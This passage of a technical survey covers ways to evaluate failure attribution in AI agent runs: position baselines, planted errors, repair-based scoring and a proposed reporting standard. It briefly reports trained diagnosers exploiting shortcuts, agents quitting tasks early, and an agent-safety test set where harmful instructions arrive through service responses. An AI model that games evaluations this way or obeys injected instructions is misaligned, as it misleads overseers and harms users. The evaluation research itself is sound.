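A method can also match the labels without analysing the run. Naagarajan and Streif studied failures in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. Most were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing, often by handing the customer to a human. No single step made such a failure unavoidable, so the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end. On three sets of runs, a rule that always names the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and it beat every method Naagarajan and Streif tested on those runs.

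They then looked for failures with a real decisive step, meaning the agent's first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer lead to the right final state. A program checked for this after each change. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step. These steps tended to fall in the middle of the run, and always guessing the last step identified them little better than chance.

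*ReplayRCA* attributes the range of 67% to 96% to existing test sets in general, but it comes from three sets that Naagarajan and Streif generated themselves. On Who&When, the best fixed-position rule scores only 12% to 16%. Even that matters, because always naming the last step would score 12% on the hand-built teams, where the best original result was 8.8%.

Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting the *positional lift*:

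$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best position rule}$$

Each candidate rule names the same position in every run, either the first, middle or last step. To keep the comparison fair, the tester picks the best rule on half of the runs and scores it on the other half. Comparing a method's score with that rule's score can reverse a conclusion about the method. The 52% on Who&When is 36 points above the best position rule, while one method's 53% on the τ-bench airline tasks is 35 points below the best rule for those tasks.

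A model can understand a run and still have a negative lift because it defines the decisive step differently. This accounted for much of one language model's error. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

### Recovering a planted error

Planting an error avoids the argument over labels, because the tester knows where the error is. *AgenTracer* (2025) used this method, along with counterfactual replay of failed runs, to produce training data for a small model that finds errors. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures made by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then planting an error. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), the error is planted by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt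 at that step and letting the run continue.

The exact replay matters because agents may make new mistakes if the tester regenerates the earlier part of the run. Suppose 20% of regenerated runs are bound to fail because of a mistake before the planted step, and the planted error makes half of the others fail. Then 60% of the runs fail, and in a third of those failures the planted error is labelled as the cause even though an earlier mistake was responsible. *Who&When Pro* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp) raises this objection to *AgenTracer*, which regenerates the whole run, but gives no figure for how often such mislabelling happens.

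A frozen prefix removes this problem, but planted errors still need a rerun control. When Luan and colleagues reran successful runs without changing anything, more than half of the reruns failed.

Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. Xu and Gao examined 311 Who&When Pro runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. A simple program that looked at the words of one step at a time found the planted error in all 311 runs, and in 95% of 3,276 runs by another agent. In one ALFAgent run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found the book. A reader would have to check earlier steps to recognise this mistake, but the program didn't need to. In 310 of the ALFAgent runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error, so a rule that picked the last step containing reasoning was almost always right.

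General-purpose models didn't fully use these clues. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors, Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2% and o3 found 56.3%. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels found at least 99.7%, but adding ordinary reasoning after the error lowered their accuracy by 31 to 99 points, because they had learned to detect where the reasoning stops. The same change lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 by at most 9 points. This may be relevant to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs on the grounds that models have nearly mastered them.

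Results on AFTraj, a test set that mixes planted and natural failures, show how much a method's accuracy can depend on the type of failure. The table gives the share of failures in which each method identified the correct turn.

| Method | 108 planted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads the words of one turn | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
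| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word-reading program and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because of the mix of planted and natural failures, and GPT-4.1 would win easily if more of them were natural. The kind of task explains some of the gap, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the tool-use failures were natural. Among the 68 tool-use failures, the program's advantage on planted errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, with a confidence interval that included zero. In a larger sample of tool-use tasks, however, the words of a turn still helped to locate planted errors but not natural ones.

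### Repairing the failed run

*ReplayRCA* scores a diagnosis by whether it leads to a successful repair. Its tasks take place in the simulated back office of an online shop, where a single agent handles refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A second model is given the whole failed run and told that it failed, but not why. It then names one step and one replacement action. The program restores the run to that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. As a rerun control, which the paper calls a placebo, it also runs five continuations with the agent's original action at the same step. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

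The benchmark contains 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. A failure was included only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three attempts and at most one of five unchanged continuations from the agent's first irreversible action succeeded. The table shows five of the 13 models that *ReplayRCA* tested.

| Model | Improvement over the rerun control (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.3 | 40 to 63 |
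| Kimi K3 | 48.4 | 38 to 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.9 | 32 to 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 26 to 47 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 22 to 43 |

These results don't give a reliable ranking. None of the 78 pairwise differences among the 13 models was significant after correction for multiple tests. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4, which would have put it fourth.

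Runs continued unchanged succeeded about 4.5% of the time from the steps Grok 4.7 chose and 27.7% from random steps, so a control from random steps would have understated the improvement. The control repeats the agent's original action instead of letting the agent choose again, so the score overstates the diagnosis's effect if the agent would have chosen correctly on a second try.

Naming the last step worked less well here than on τ-bench. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to correct the last one.

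All the tasks involve one agent, so the benchmark can't show how well models diagnose a misleading message or two agents that repeat each other's errors. Also, 41 of the 62 failures came from one small model.

### Why a successful repair need not identify the cause

*ReplayRCA* gives the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy at step 5 or entering the right amount at step 40 can repair the run. Both repairs earn full credit, but only the repair at step 5 explains why the agent chose the wrong amount.

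A repair can also succeed because it contains information the agent should have found itself. *ReplayRCA* reduces this risk by limiting a repair to one tool call and removing or shortening the call's free text, so the diagnosing model can't send the agent a plan. *CausalFlow* is more exposed to this problem because the model that wrote its corrections could see the right answer.

A failed repair doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong. For five of the 62 failures, none of the 13 models produced a repair in any continuation. Some failures combine several independent mistakes that one action can't fix. If the payment agent received a false returns report and also misread the refund limit, correcting the report may still leave the payment wrong.

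Scoring models by agreement with a label can rank them quite differently from scoring them by repair. In place of a label, *ReplayRCA* used the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra had the highest agreement, matching that step on 87% of the failures, but came eighth on repair. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.43.

A tester can learn more about the cause by also running the test in reverse. They take a successful run, insert the suspected error, and compare the result with that of a harmless edit at the same point. In the refund system, the tester should try the false returns report with both correct and incorrect policy reports.

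### Predicting what happens in fresh runs

Correcting the returns report shows that the report affected the payment, but not why the returns agent got it wrong. Suppose the tester thinks the agent confused two similar order numbers. If that is right, the agent should often make the same mistake on new claims where the warehouse holds an item with a similar order number. If the error was random, similar numbers should make no difference.

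The tester writes down the prediction and runs 200 new claims, half of them with a similar order number in the warehouse records. If 45 reports are wrong in that half and 10 in the other, the explanation has passed a test it could easily have failed. The tester can then change the order numbers so that they no longer look alike, which should reduce the 45 errors to about 10. If about 10 reports are wrong in each half of the original test, the explanation is probably wrong, even though correcting the original report repaired the run.

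The benchmarks above score diagnoses by labels or repairs, so their scores don't measure how often a diagnosis would pass this check. *ReplayRCA* does use fresh attempts to select its failures. Its workers failed 124 first attempts cleanly, and 78 of those failures recurred at least once in two more attempts. The other 46 may have depended on chance or on conditions that rarely arise. For such failures, a tester may need many new runs to check an explanation.

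Checking a diagnosis is harder with better agents. In 210 attempts by a stronger agent on similar tasks, only three failures recurred often enough to count as systematic, and the agent usually recovered from all three when the researchers restarted the failed attempts.

### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp think that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should support the claim in one of two ways:

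1. *Test the particular failure.* Restore the run to a measured standard, remove or change the suspected item, and continue the run. Repeat the continuations unless replay is exact.
2. *Use a method that has passed such tests.* Check the method on a representative set of failures whose causes reruns have confirmed, and report its accuracy and uncertainty.

In either case, the report should include a replay certificate for the system and provider the tester used, because the experiment with identical snapshots showed that agreement among restored copies isn't enough. A claim without this support may still be right, but the report should state that nobody has tested it by intervention.

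Counts from transcripts can mislead, as an analysis of ActBench, a set of 24,000 runs for testing agent safety, shows. Responses from online services carried the harmful instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried them in 84.6% of the test cases, so the high count mostly reflects how the tests were built. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that instructions from services were more or less dangerous than those that arrived by the other route.

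Neither experiment in the paper applies the proposed standard, which may be too demanding for everyday use. Each *ReplayRCA* diagnosis needs ten continuations of a long run, while reading the transcript takes one request to a model. Some runs can't be restarted, because the tools have real effects or the model is no longer available.

On TraceElephant, adding replay to diagnosis from the transcript raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more correct diagnoses in 220 failures. When the models didn't know the right answer to the task, the gain was only three. This was only a partial test of replay. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method altered the input at the suspected step and watched only three more steps. Chen and colleagues also scored the results against human labels, so a replay that exposed a wrong label would have counted as an error.

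The second option in the standard allows methods that need fewer reruns. Suppose a model reads 1,000 failed refund runs and flags one message in each as the cause of the failure. The tester picks 40 runs at random, reruns them with the message corrected and with it unchanged, and confirms the diagnosis in 24. The method is right about 60% of the time, with a 95% interval from 45% to 74%. That may be good enough for deciding which agent to improve, but not for blaming one agent for one customer's loss. The tester has to repeat the check when the agents or their tasks change.

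### A checklist for judging a report

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What does the report claim? | Whether it concerns one run, the average run or the reason for a mistake |
| Did the tester rerun anything? | Real continuations, or a cheaper method that the tester checked against reruns |
| How accurate was the restoration? | A measured rate of agreement with the original run, with nothing changed |
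| What would have happened anyway? | A rerun control from the same step, with the same number of continuations |
| Could a simple rule do as well? | Scores for always naming the first, middle or last step, and for reading one step at a time |
| Who decided the right answers? | The labelling rule, the rate of agreement, and how the scoring treats several acceptable answers |
| Were the errors natural? | Separate results for planted and natural failures, and a frozen prefix before each planted error |
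| What did the repair change? | Whether it corrected the suspected error, worked around it or supplied the answer |
| Could several messages share the blame? | Tests that change related messages together, and tests of the inputs the agents shared |
| Does the explanation hold elsewhere? | A prediction made in advance and tested on fresh runs, including some that should succeed |
| How certain is the result? | The number of separate failures, confidence intervals, and a correction for every comparison made |
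| Does the evidence fit the system? | Tests with several agents and current models, if the report makes claims about them |
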